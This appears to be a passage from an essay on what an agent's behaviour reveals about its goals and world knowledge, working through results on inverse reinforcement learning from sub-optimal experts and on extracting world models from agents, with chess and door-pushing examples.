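In chess, we can readily assume that players want to win, so the lost queen counts as a mistake. The goal of a character in a conversation is less obvious. A pupil who doesn't know an answer and one who hides it can write the same words. Activations may distinguish them, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of evidence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and still find limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new setting.

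Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, offer a partial reply that uses agents of different skill. Suppose a professional racing driver takes the inside line through a corner and a trainee takes the outside line, after which they drive identically. Each line has an unknown reward between 0 and 1. If we know that the professional is optimal, then:

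reward(inside) ≥ reward(outside)

If we also know that the trainee's choice costs at most 0.1, then:

reward(inside) − reward(outside) ≤ 0.1

If every pair of rewards was equally plausible at the start, the second condition removes 81% of the pairs the first allowed. The trainee's driving shows the outside line can't be much worse.

The key assumption is that we know one agent is optimal and have a limit on how much each of the others loses. This knowledge doesn't come from the demonstrations. Poiani and colleagues note that a weaker agent adds nothing if the limit is very loose or if the agent behaves exactly like the optimal one. The second condition only brings the two rewards closer together, so it can't rule out that both drivers are indifferent between the lines.

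Chess ratings measure how often players win, so using them to set such limits when inferring a player's goal assumes that the goal is to win. They also compare players with one another rather than with perfect play.

### How much weak play can reveal

If we know an agent's goal, we can instead ask what its choices reveal about its knowledge of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works, and shows how to extract this information from its choices.

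Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when someone pushes it. An agent gets 20 pushes and must commit at the start to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. At k = 5, the "at most" goal has a 42% chance of success, so a good agent commits to "more". At k = 6, the "at most" goal has a 61% chance, so the agent switches. The switch shows us that the door opens about 6 times in 20, without our asking the agent about the door.

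The accuracy of this method depends on how capable the agent is. Let P be the true probability of an outcome, and n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its shortfall, so that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

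For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals | Shortfall | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |

An agent with a large shortfall can still reveal a lot if it pursues very long goals. The guarantee in the last row is useless, since a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, no method can recover these probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly.

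Random choice makes extraction harder. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but the proof requires a shortfall below one half. An agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice carries no information about the door.

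These results don't apply directly to Maia-2, which takes a rating as input rather than a goal, but they explain why weak play is poor evidence of what a player knows. In chess the consequences of a move are certain, so P is 0 or 1 and the formula gives zero error. That guarantee holds only if the agent has some chance of reaching every goal a perfect player could reach. A beginner who knows exactly how the bishop and knight move, but can never force checkmate with them, doesn't meet this condition.

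The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Richens and colleagues' experiments, the extracted models were accurate on average when agents did well at most long goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They acknowledge that their method may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that probes may succeed where the method fails. A model may still represent a fact that we can't extract from its moves at a rating of 1000. The weights are the same at that rating and the highest one, so moves at the highest rating are better behavioural evidence of what the weights contain.
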